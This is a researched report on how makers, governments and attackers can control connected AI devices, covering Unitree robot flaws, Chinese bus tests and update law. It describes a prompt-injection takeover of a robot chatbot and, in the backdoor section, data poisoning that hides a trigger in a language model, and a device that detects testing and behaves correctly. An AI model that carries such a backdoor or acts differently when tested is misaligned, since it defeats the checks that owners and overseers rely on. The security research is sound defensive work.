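Unitree called this a vulnerability, not a backdoor. In a statement published by TechBullion as *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it said hackers had illegally obtained a key held by the outside company that ran the service. Unitree also said that customers could see the service's files on the robot and that the Go1 stayed offline unless they connected it. Unitree changed the key on 24 March and shut the service down five days later.

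Changing the key closed this route for every Go1 at once. A curious owner could have discovered the service through a file, but AHA! found no mention of it in the robot's documentation and no way for owners to opt in or out. Unitree pointed to a warning about risks in a separate service agreement. Makris told Axios that the researchers couldn't say whether Unitree had meant to create a way to watch its customers or had just programmed carelessly.

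### The network and the cloud

A signature on an update does not protect the commands and conversations that devices also exchange with servers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a shorter account of the G1 findings, reports that the robot's chat program did not check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. Someone who controlled the network could therefore pose as the server. This exposes the robots on that network, whereas a flaw in the maker's cloud can expose robots everywhere.

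Speakers at a December 2025 talk hosted by the German hackers' association CCC reported using a cloud flaw to take over any Unitree G1 connected to the internet. Unitree (2026) said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. That figure covers all its humanoid models, and some of the robots may never go online, so it gives only a rough idea of the number exposed.

Household robots can have the same kind of fault. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who extracted the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to control another. The certificate should have worked only for its own vacuum, but it could send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this on only two vacuums, both their own, but in 24 hours saw about 674,000 vacuums in one region send replies linked to the command feature. SharkNinja, the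 manufacturer, corrected the permissions on its servers by July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

### The dispute over the G1's telemetry

The G1 uses its connections to the maker for telemetry as well as updates. Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot contacts two servers within seconds of starting. It sends a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds, covering its battery, tilt, joint positions and temperatures, and running programs. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the owner, request for consent or way to opt out.

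The two accounts of the research differ on whether the robot also sends out sound and pictures. The full study calls the G1 a Trojan horse for surveillance, but the shorter account says the researchers' limited inspection could not confirm that it sends either. They saw audio, video and map data moving between programs inside the robot, and software that could send video to the cloud.

The amount of data they captured doesn't suggest continuous recording. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server:

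187,378 × 8 ÷ 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

The 187 kilobytes the robot sent in ten minutes are far too little for video and less than an ordinary phone call uses. Two or three of the 4.5-kilobyte reports account for only a small part of that total. The study also gives a rate of 1.03 million bits per second for this connection, but this doesn't match the total, since the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes at that average rate. A ten-minute capture can't rule out recordings sent at other times or to other servers.

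Unitree replied that its robots are offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The company said the data go to servers in Singapore or the customer's region, while Mayoral-Vilches traced them to servers in China. The robot's settings list separate addresses for China and the rest of the world, but these don't establish where the servers are.

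Unitree also said it does not collect private data without consent. But its privacy policy for the Go2 robot dog lists exceptions, including matters directly related to national security. No independent audit was known to have settled the dispute, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which summarises a report by Tech Times.

### Attacks on the device itself

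On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a Unitree robot's Wi-Fi. It gave an attacker within range full control of the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which all relied on the same built-in keys. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a flaw database, Unitree's models use firmware from a common codebase, which explains how one mistake could affect all four.

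The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. Suppose a warehouse has 64 robots within range of one another, one of them is infected, and each infected robot infects one more every ten minutes. The number of infected robots would double each time, reaching all 64 within an hour. A robot alone in a house would infect no others until its owner took it near other robots, such as at a repair shop or a trade fair.

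An attacker with full control of a device can also block the updates that would fix it. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that malicious software could, without the owner knowing, stop a robot from installing new firmware. Someone would then have to repair each robot by hand.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and said the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. A year later, according to Humanoid Guide, independent researchers had still not documented a public patch.

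In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that each could give an attacker full control of the robot, one through the local network and the other starting from Bluetooth. The Bluetooth attack needed a key specific to that robot, which suggests that Unitree had changed at least part of the earlier design, where one key worked for the whole fleet. But Unitree's cloud gave the robot's key to anyone with an account, without checking who owned the robot.

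Laflamme showed that the attack could pass from one robot to another, but tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree added the ownership check in July, which stopped the demonstrated route from working before Laflamme published it. Modern Robotics reported that firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not verified this. Unitree paid a reward. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Laflamme considered the company's cooperation close to ideal, a marked change from the complaints of 2025.

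Laflamme warned that an attacker could replace the AI models on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms, or switch off its collision detection. Such an attacker wouldn't need to send an update, so checking the signatures of downloaded updates wouldn't help.

Owners can reduce the risk by turning off Bluetooth and keeping robots on a separate Wi-Fi network, as Mayoral-Vilches recommends. Makers can use remote attestation, in which a device proves to a server that it is running approved software. Oesch and colleagues caution that attestation shows a device's state only at the time of the check, and that cutting off a suspect device can do harm if it is a heart monitor.

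An attacker can learn from a captured device without changing anything on it. If the whole fleet uses the same model, an image designed to fool the captured copy will fool the others too. Giving devices different models might help, but Oesch and colleagues regard this as an open question, and the maker would have to test every version.

### Skills and stored knowledge

A skill from another developer needs access to the motors, but it shouldn't be able to change the operating system. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026) described taking full control of a Unitree Go2 robot by tampering with programs that owners build from ready-made blocks in a phone app. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27510 Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* attributes this to missing checks, which let the robot accept altered programs. Pressing a button on the controller could run the malicious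 code again later.

Attackers can also get in through stored knowledge. Paganini reports that one of the August flaws was in a feature for uploading "knowledge" to the G1's chatbot. The feature checked uploads poorly, so an attacker could place a program where the robot would run it with full rights. The speakers at the CCC talk also gained full control through prompt injection, which means giving an AI model instructions that its maker did not intend it to follow.

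In each case the robot treated outside material as safe to run or obey. Signing a skill shows who published it, and a review may catch malicious code. If the review fails, limited permissions still help, because a malicious dance routine could make the robot fall over but not replace its vision model. A malicious package in a skill store could reach everyone who installs it, though none of these researchers reported finding one in Unitree's store.

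### Why a signed model can still hide a backdoor

A signature shows only where a file came from. If an attacker has put poisoned examples into the training data, the model learns a backdoor before the maker signs the file, and every device then accepts the file because its signature is valid.

Oesch and colleagues conclude that testing the model's behaviour is then the main way to detect the problem. But a backdoor might, for example, make a delivery robot ignore people only when it sees a particular sticker, and the maker is unlikely to test that sticker by chance. A compromised device might also detect that it is being tested and give the correct responses.

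Testing training data in separate batches can also miss the danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with no visible effect on its own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data. They told a language model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained further on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

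Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data let the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the likely trigger. Their simplified model gives the share of the hidden behaviour that the new model picks up:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

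Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

and adding 100,000 clean examples gives

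L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%

The effect also appeared in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Some training images had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. Without clean versions of those digits in the training data, the network misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. Adding the clean versions raised this to 60.5%, but the network misread almost no images without the patch. In a test with harmful behaviour, the training examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a special instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed about the same as before training.

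Nobody has shown this effect in a product. Apart from the digit reader, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, with data they built themselves, and almost always trained adapters instead of all the weights. They did not test full retraining of larger models. On-device models are often this small and may use adapters, so this limitation matters less for phones than for cloud models. Large amounts of poison can also work without clean data, as they did in one of the two models at about 50,000 examples.

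A maker that trains on recordings from its fleet should test the model trained on the complete mixture of data, not only a trial model trained on one suspicious batch. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing marks that identify where data came from, since a model could learn them as triggers, but they have not tested this.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

No account of these flaws describes an attack that injured a person or damaged property. GCVE lists only a proof of concept for UniPwn. The security company Rescana issued an "active exploitation alert" about the August 2026 flaws, but according to its text, only researchers had used them. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) recorded another critical flaw in the Go2, also with no known exploitation.

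Hackers have broken into AI devices on a large scale at least once. In 2021 they gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras from the security company Verkada, which ran AI on the cameras themselves. According to Oesch and colleagues, the hackers also reached audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. This was a serious breach of privacy, but it resulted from poor passwords and network controls, not from a malicious update. In its statement about the Go1, Unitree also described hackers changing programs and watching video on customers' machines, but it named no victims and may have been referring to the researchers who reported the flaw.

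The lack of known injuries is weak evidence about the future. Humanoids are still rare, and Humanoid Guide reports that 74% of those Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. An owner could also mistake an attack for an ordinary malfunction.

Many flaws remain unfixed in the meantime. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics reports that 167 of its 255 robot-specific entries describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in and without any action by the owner. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, and found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127.

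## What can a manufacturer or a government do through the connection?

A manufacturer has the signing keys and runs the update servers, so a device accepts a harmful change from its manufacturer as readily as a repair, even though someone else owns the device. The manufacturer can change how the device behaves, remove a function, disable the device completely or close a service it depends on. A government with authority over the manufacturer can order any of these actions.

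Companies have already used such powers. Tesla once remotely removed driver-assistance features from a used Model S whose buyer thought they came with the car, and restored them in early 2020 after press reports. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in occupied Ukraine, but the machines reportedly wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. The same kind of lock could also stop a farmer in the middle of a harvest.

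### Two buses in a mine

Ruter runs public transport in and around Oslo. In August 2026, 305 of its 1,401 buses were Chinese-made, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. Ruter wanted to know whether a manufacturer could disable a bus from abroad or use it for surveillance. On 14 August 2025 (Newsday, 2025), it tested a bus in a mine at Sandvika, where rock blocked outside signals. It examined two buses in all, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Both have human drivers and much simpler software than a driverless taxi, but the Yutong connects to its maker in much the same way as a driverless taxi does.

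The Yutong bus could receive remote updates through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, while the VDL couldn't receive them at all. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that this connection reaches the control system for the battery and power supply, so the maker could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. *Lion Cage*, Indstøy and Tjomsland's slides on the test, makes the stronger claim that Yutong can remotely change, disable or destroy the bus's software.

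Testers found a remote route to the systems that keep a Yutong bus running, and inferred that Yutong could use it to stop the bus. They did not describe stopping a bus this way themselves, and nobody reported that Yutong had ever done so. Yutong couldn't drive the bus by remote control, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025).

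The surveillance results were more reassuring. Ruter said that the buses' cameras weren't connected to the internet, although in the slides this applies only to the exterior cameras. The interior cameras of both buses had an online connection to a partner company in Sweden. The testers also found security holes in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. The risks therefore also depended on the conduct and security of companies other than Yutong.

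*Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'* (2025), in the trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, objected that Ruter had compared a modern Chinese bus with an old European one without comparable online functions. This is a fair criticism of any claim that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*, in Sustainable Bus, notes that a new Mercedes bus also receives remote updates. But the criticism doesn't affect what Ruter found in the Yutong.

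### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote interference "technically impossible", according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS. The company said its update system has no physical connection to the steering, brakes or propulsion, and that remote updates affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics. This contradicts the Norwegian slides, which show that the connection can reach the battery, motor and controls.

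Yutong also said that it tells customers what each update contains and installs it only after they agree. Even if Yutong always does this, it might still be able to install an update without asking. An owner who fears that the Chinese government could order Yutong to do so needs to know whether the bus blocks updates that the operator hasn't approved.

Customers can also remove the SIM card, which Yutong says doesn't affect normal driving. The Norwegian investigators agreed that this would prevent a remote shutdown, but Sustainable Bus reports that they expected it to disable essential connected services too.

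Ruter chose to keep the connection and control it. The Yutong bus has only one digital route to its critical systems, so Ruter can put a firewall there. Ruter can also delay incoming signals so that its staff have time to examine an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the newspaper Aftenposten that the results were not as bad as feared.

This solution may not last. Indstøy and Tjomsland expect driver assistance and autonomy to tie cameras, steering and power together so closely that operators can no longer isolate them. Ruter compares the functions of today's buses to those of a car from 2016 and wants stricter purchasing rules before the next generation arrives.

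### The Danish and British reviews

The Danish transport company Movia had begun asking about Chinese buses before Ruter published its results. Yutong made 262 of the 613 buses that Movia needed for a normal weekday, according to Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), which includes a letter to Movia from the Danish civil protection agency. The agency knew of no case of anyone remotely disabling an electric bus. It warned that a compromised component shared by many buses could let an attacker disrupt the whole fleet, whoever made the buses. It also advised Movia to consider the laws of a supplier's home country, such as China's 2017 intelligence law.

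Movia released an assessment by the consulting firm EY on 16 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that the assessment gave Movia no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong's paperwork fully met the criteria for software updates. But EY relied on documents and questionnaires and didn't test a bus, so it couldn't settle whether the Norwegian testers or Yutong were right about the wiring. Movia still plans to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) also reported that Movia would tighten security.

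The British government's investigation was still open on 11 March 2026, according to *Buses*, a transport minister's answer to Parliament (Lightwood, 2026). RSIS, however, reported that the government had finished it in January and agreed that remote shutdown was possible.

The Transport Secretary reported the outcome in a letter of 22 May. Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), says the government considers the risk managed. England has just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of the total, and mechanics update them in a workshop, not remotely. If operators always follow this procedure, Yutong can't send a harmful update overnight. But a bus could still have a live connection for diagnostics, and the summary doesn't mention any test of what that connection can reach.

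Norway has not banned Chinese buses either. In August 2026 its government proposed security guidance for public buyers and an exemption, where security requires it, from the rule that new buses must be emission-free. The deadline for comments is 19 November, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026).

### The American dilemma

When the United States restricted whole categories of foreign-made devices, it nearly cut off their security fixes. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the communications regulator, before anyone can sell them there. The FCC won't authorise new equipment on its Covered List, which lists equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk.

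In October 2025 the FCC also barred "permissive changes" to covered equipment. A maker can normally make these changes, which include software updates, to an authorised device without applying for a new authorisation. When the FCC then added entire categories to the list of covered equipment, the ban extended to devices that people already owned. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026), without a waiver manufacturers might not have been able to send even basic security patches.

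| Foreign-made equipment | Added to the list | First waiver ran until | Updates now allowed until at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Consumer routers | March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Mobile robots and power inverters | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

The FCC extended the first two waivers on 8 May 2026. It issued a waiver for robots and inverters on the day it listed them. The waivers cover software and firmware updates that protect consumers from harm, for instance by closing security holes, keeping a device working, or keeping it compatible with new operating systems and networks. They apply only to models the FCC authorised before it listed their category.

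A pure capability upgrade doesn't clearly fit any of these purposes. The waiver may be hard to apply to AI models because one file of weights can combine a repair with a new ability.

According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the robot category covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, sense their surroundings, connect to a network, and run software that controls functions such as movement or data collection. The definition explicitly counts AI model weights as software. It excludes cars, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. A manufacturer can still get a new robot model approved if the Department of War finds the risk acceptable.

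The security agencies were worried about remote control as well as supply chains. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) quotes their warnings that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots" and that foreign companies could switch off inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries for the grid. In August the government limited the inverter category to models that can connect to the public grid, because the others posed only local risks. Many inverters shutting down at once could threaten the grid.

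Yet the waiver leaves the makers' update channels open on devices already in use, so the danger the agencies described remains. A temporary waiver still makes sense, because closing the channels might be worse. A robot with an unpatched flaw like those researchers found in Unitree's models is exposed to any attacker who knows of it, whereas an update channel mainly gives power to the maker and to whoever can give the maker orders.

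Shops may continue to sell robot models that the FCC authorised before July 2026. But unless the FCC extends or replaces the waiver, someone who buys one in December 2028 can count on only a few weeks of permitted updates.

The new category also depends on where a robot is made, not on who controls its updates. It covers a robot that an American company builds abroad, but not one that counts as American-made, even if its update server is in another country.

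### When the maker closes the service

Owners are more likely to lose a device because its maker runs out of money than because of sabotage. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it would close after an investment fell through. Its $799 robot, Moxie, used language models in the cloud to talk with children. Without the company's servers it would lose this main function, and parents had to explain to their children why it would stop talking.

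Embodied then sent a last update that let Moxie connect to a different server, and a developer released OpenMoxie, free software for running one on a home computer. Owners could use it to get their robot talking again if the robot had received the update while Embodied's servers were still running. They needed some technical skill. They also needed an OpenAI account, because the home server still relied on OpenAI's cloud model for conversation.

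Owners of the AI Pin recovered much less. The American company Humane had launched this wearable assistant in 2024 for $699 plus a monthly subscription. On 18 February 2025 it announced that the computer maker HP was buying most of its technology and that the pins would lose their connection to Humane's servers ten days later. After that, they could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions, though Humane said offline functions such as showing the battery level would still work. Humane gave refunds only for recent purchases and deleted customers' stored data after the deadline.

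Neato's robot vacuums fared better because they navigate on their own. Neato's German parent, Vorwerk, closed the business in 2023 and promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years, but announced in October 2025 that it would shut the service down early. Owners could still start cleaning by pressing a button on the vacuum, but they lost the app's schedules and remote control.

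### When a government withdraws the model

A government can also force a healthy company to withdraw a cloud model it wants to keep offering. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). They returned 19 days later.

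A household robot that used one of these models to plan its chores would have lost its planner between 11 and 13 June, even though the files on the robot hadn't changed. A careful developer would have prepared a fallback, such as a weaker model on the robot or a cloud model from another company. But if the developer had tested the robot only with the original planner, switching to the fallback would have been an untested downgrade. Version pinning wouldn't have helped, because the pinned model was no longer available.

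The order affected models on a company's own servers, which the company could switch off. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, unless their devices accept a remote command to delete it. This difficulty helps owners who depend on the model, but it is a problem when a government has a good reason to stop the model's use.

### What owners can control

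Local operation gives the strongest protection against a cloud service shutting down. A device's essential functions should work without a server, as Neato's did, even if other features need one. For example, a robot that lifts patients should be able to put someone down safely if it loses its cloud planner during a lift.

Owners can also insist on local updates. In Singapore, authorised staff update public buses on site through a cable, RSIS reports. If this took half an hour per bus, one technician would need about 19 eight-hour days to update Ruter's 305 Chinese-made buses. That may be acceptable for routine changes but is slow for an urgent security fix. Using a cable also doesn't reveal what is in the file, so if the maker has hidden a command to stop the bus on a certain date, the technician will install it along with the update.

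An owner-controlled gateway, like the one Ruter is developing, sits between the device and the outside world. It can block unexpected connections and hold back an update until the owner has tried it on one vehicle. This would protect the rest of the fleet from a change that does immediate harm, but not from one set to take effect on a later date. If the maker encrypts its updates, the owner may be able to see only where a file came from and how large it is.

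A delay can also conflict with the device's own defences. Under TUF, the signing system described earlier, a gateway that held everything back for a week would let the timestamp file expire, which would look like a freeze attack. The gateway would have to let fresh timestamps through and hold back only the update, and the device would have to tolerate the wait. The owner also needs staff who can decide quickly, because known security holes stay open during the inspection. A large bus company can pay for such staff, but most households can't.

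Gateways don't help owners once the maker has closed. A maker can prepare for that case by placing its software in escrow, where an independent party holds a copy and releases it if the maker goes bankrupt or ends support. Besides the source code, the new operator needs the model weights, the tools that build the software and instructions for running the server.

The signing key is the hardest item to hand over. Devices would reject the new operator's fixes if they weren't signed with it, but if the escrow agent published the key, anyone could sign an update for the whole fleet. A final update that lets each owner add their own key would be safer, but the maker has to prepare that update before running out of money.

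Escrow also can't include what the maker doesn't own. Embodied could give Moxie's owners a way to run a server, but not the commercial language model that generated Moxie's replies. A model the maker does own may still be too large for customers to run. One with 300 billion weights takes up 300 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, far more than the working memory of an ordinary home computer.

A contract can require the maker to ask before each update, report incidents, give notice before ending a service and support the device for a minimum number of years. These terms work best against a solvent company that a court can reach. A bankrupt maker may have no staff left to carry out its promises, and a maker under a government order may have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law. A person buying one robot usually can't negotiate these terms.

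Public buyers have more influence and can spread their purchases among several makers so that no single company can stop most of the fleet. This costs money, and Movia estimated that using European instead of Chinese electric buses would raise its operators' costs by 2.2% to 4.5%. Making changes also takes time, because Movia's bus contracts can run for up to 14 years and it can't demand replacement buses before a contract ends. The last of its current contracts could run until 2041, so Movia may have to renegotiate them if it wants control over updates sooner.

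## When does the law require approval for a remote update?

A large bus company can put rules about updates into a contract, but most owners have to rely on the law. Product approval traditionally covers one version, which the maker or an outside body tests before the sale, and every unit leaving the factory matches that version. A month later, an AI device can be running a different model while its certificate still describes the old one.

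The law can require approval for each significant change, which stops some harmful updates but also delays repairs. An authority can also approve a plan of future changes along with the original product, which saves time later but works only for changes the maker can foresee. Or it can leave updates to the maker and act once a defect appears, as US regulators do with vehicle recalls. Most laws on updates combine these methods.

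The same update can therefore need approval under one law and not under another. Suppose a maker retrains a device's perception model, which recognises the objects around it. The maker then tests the old and new versions for 1,000 hours, during which the device meets 100 obstacles.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles detected | 96 | 98 |
| Obstacles missed | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |

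The new model misses half as many obstacles but raises twice as many false alarms. If one miss does as much harm as w false alarms, the total harm changes from 4w + 5 to 2w + 10, so the update makes the device safer only if w is more than 2.5. The value of w depends on the device. A false alarm makes a slow delivery robot stop for a moment, but it could make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. In a hospital, nurses who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

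### Cars under UN Regulation 156

In the EU, the UK and many other countries, an authority must confirm that a vehicle model meets the technical rules before it can be sold, a step called type approval. UN Regulation 156, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and in force since January 2021, covers software changes after approval. The EU has added it to its own requirements for approving vehicles, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

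The authority doesn't have to approve every update. It mainly audits the maker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, testing and recording updates. If these are adequate, the maker receives a certificate valid for up to three years. Under UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of the regulation, the authority can make further checks at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker stops complying. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes such audits in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as very different from conventional vehicle regulation.

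For each update, the maker must work out which approved systems the change affects and which other systems depend on them. It must also confirm that the update fits the latest known hardware and software of the vehicles that will receive it. If the update adds, changes or switches on a function that the vehicle lacked at approval, the maker has to consider whether:

- the approval file needs new information
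- the old test results no longer cover the vehicle
- the changed function affects the approval

If the existing approval no longer covers the updated car, the maker needs an extension or a new approval. The maker compares the updated car with the approved one, not just with the previous version, so this check can catch a new ability, but only if the maker knows the car has gained it.

The maker also has a commercial interest in deciding that its own update needs no approval. To counter this, the regulation requires the maker to document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the configuration before and after, and whether the maker sought approval. An investigator can later find out what the maker decided and why, though by then vehicles are already using the update.

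Cars can also carry software identification numbers called RXSWINs, where X is the number of a UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so the number for steering software is the R79SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number may run different versions. To tell them apart, the inspector needs the maker's records, which list each version with hashes or similar data for checking the files.

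The UN's vehicle experts are working to extend the use of these numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* says that under a revised version of Regulation 156, a maker that updates cars already on the road needs a number for each approval it assesses, unless it plans no updates for that system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) summarises a plan to add software update rules to 13 regulations. The plan would let makers seek separate approvals for the software in older cars and in new ones, whose hardware may have changed.

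UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) also requires that, before an over-the-air update, a driver or owner be able to learn its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long it will take and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards they must be able to find out whether it succeeded. If an update requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, a qualified person must be present or in control.

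Whether the retrained perception model needs new approval depends on what it controls. If it triggers automatic emergency braking, which needs its own approval, the old braking tests probably no longer cover the car. The car now reacts to different objects and brakes for no reason twice as often, so the maker would have to go back to the authority. If the model only draws nearby vehicles on the dashboard screen, the maker could record its assessment, inform the owner and send the update.

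### China's four routes

Chinese rules give both the authorities and the owner a larger role. On 25 February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars with driver assistance and remote updates. A summary by the law firm CMS, *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, sets out four routes.

| What the update does | What the maker must do |
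|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the authorities, then proceed |
| Changes those parameters | Obtain a product change permit and file the update first |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Removes a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

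The main technical parameters are a table of specifications that the maker submits before selling a vehicle model. The notice added entries to the table, including ones on perception, driver assistance and remote updates. If the table lists only cameras and functions, the retrained model needs only a filing. If it also gives detection performance, the maker could need a permit.

The reason for the update also matters. If the maker retrained the model because the old one was missing too many obstacles, the authorities might treat the update as fixing a defect. The recall rules would then apply, however the maker describes the update. The market regulator reviews filings partly to stop companies from using upgrades to hide defects.

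Owners must confirm each update before the maker installs it. Makers must also report any collision or other accident that happens while driver assistance is in use, within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or killed. The notice sets no penalties of its own, but existing recall law allows a fine of up to 1 million yuan for a company that keeps obstructing a defect investigation.

China also has a mandatory technical standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it sets requirements for the manufacturer's management system and for the vehicle.

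In August 2025 the market regulator proposed stricter rules. *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reported that the draft would ban makers from sending out an update without filing it first, releasing software without thorough testing, or hiding defects through updates. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association said the aim was to stop companies from sending customers underdeveloped driver assistance. It is unclear whether the regulator has adopted the draft, but much of it repeats duties from the February notice, so makers already have to file their updates.

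### A plan for medical devices

In the US, a maker that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A maker that retrains its model every few months could face several applications a year. A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device, and the maker can later carry out the changes in it without a new application. The plan is optional. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance of August 2025, recommends three parts:

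- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

FDA officials explained how the parts work together in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of the guidance. The description states what each change must achieve, and the protocol gives the test methods and pass marks. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, since changes that are harmless on their own could cause trouble in combination.

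The FDA illustrated the idea in 2019 with software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan was to reduce false alarms without making the software less sensitive. If a retrained version did this, the maker could release it without another review. But if the new version could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would have to apply again before offering that feature, because the plan didn't include prediction.

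Even a change listed in the plan can fail to qualify. Suppose the retrained perception model is part of a hospital device, and the plan allows retraining if the new version detects at least 96% of obstacles and raises no more than 6 false alarms per 1,000 hours. If the update meets the detection requirement but raises too many false alarms, the plan doesn't cover it. The maker must then check whether the update needs a new application, which it usually does.

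The maker could have asked for a limit of 12 false alarms. The FDA would then have had to decide whether a device at that limit would still be safe, without seeing the updated model. A plan with looser limits therefore requires more evidence at the start but leads to fewer applications later.

Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan for changes, the FDA requires the maker to compare the new device with the version from before any planned changes. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still qualify.

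The weak point is that the FDA doesn't review a changed device again before patients depend on it. It relies on the maker to follow the protocol, judge the results honestly and keep records that an inspector can check.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for planned changes, but it covers far more than medicine. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, or safety components of such products. A perception model counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars, so the remaining rules have to come from vehicle law.

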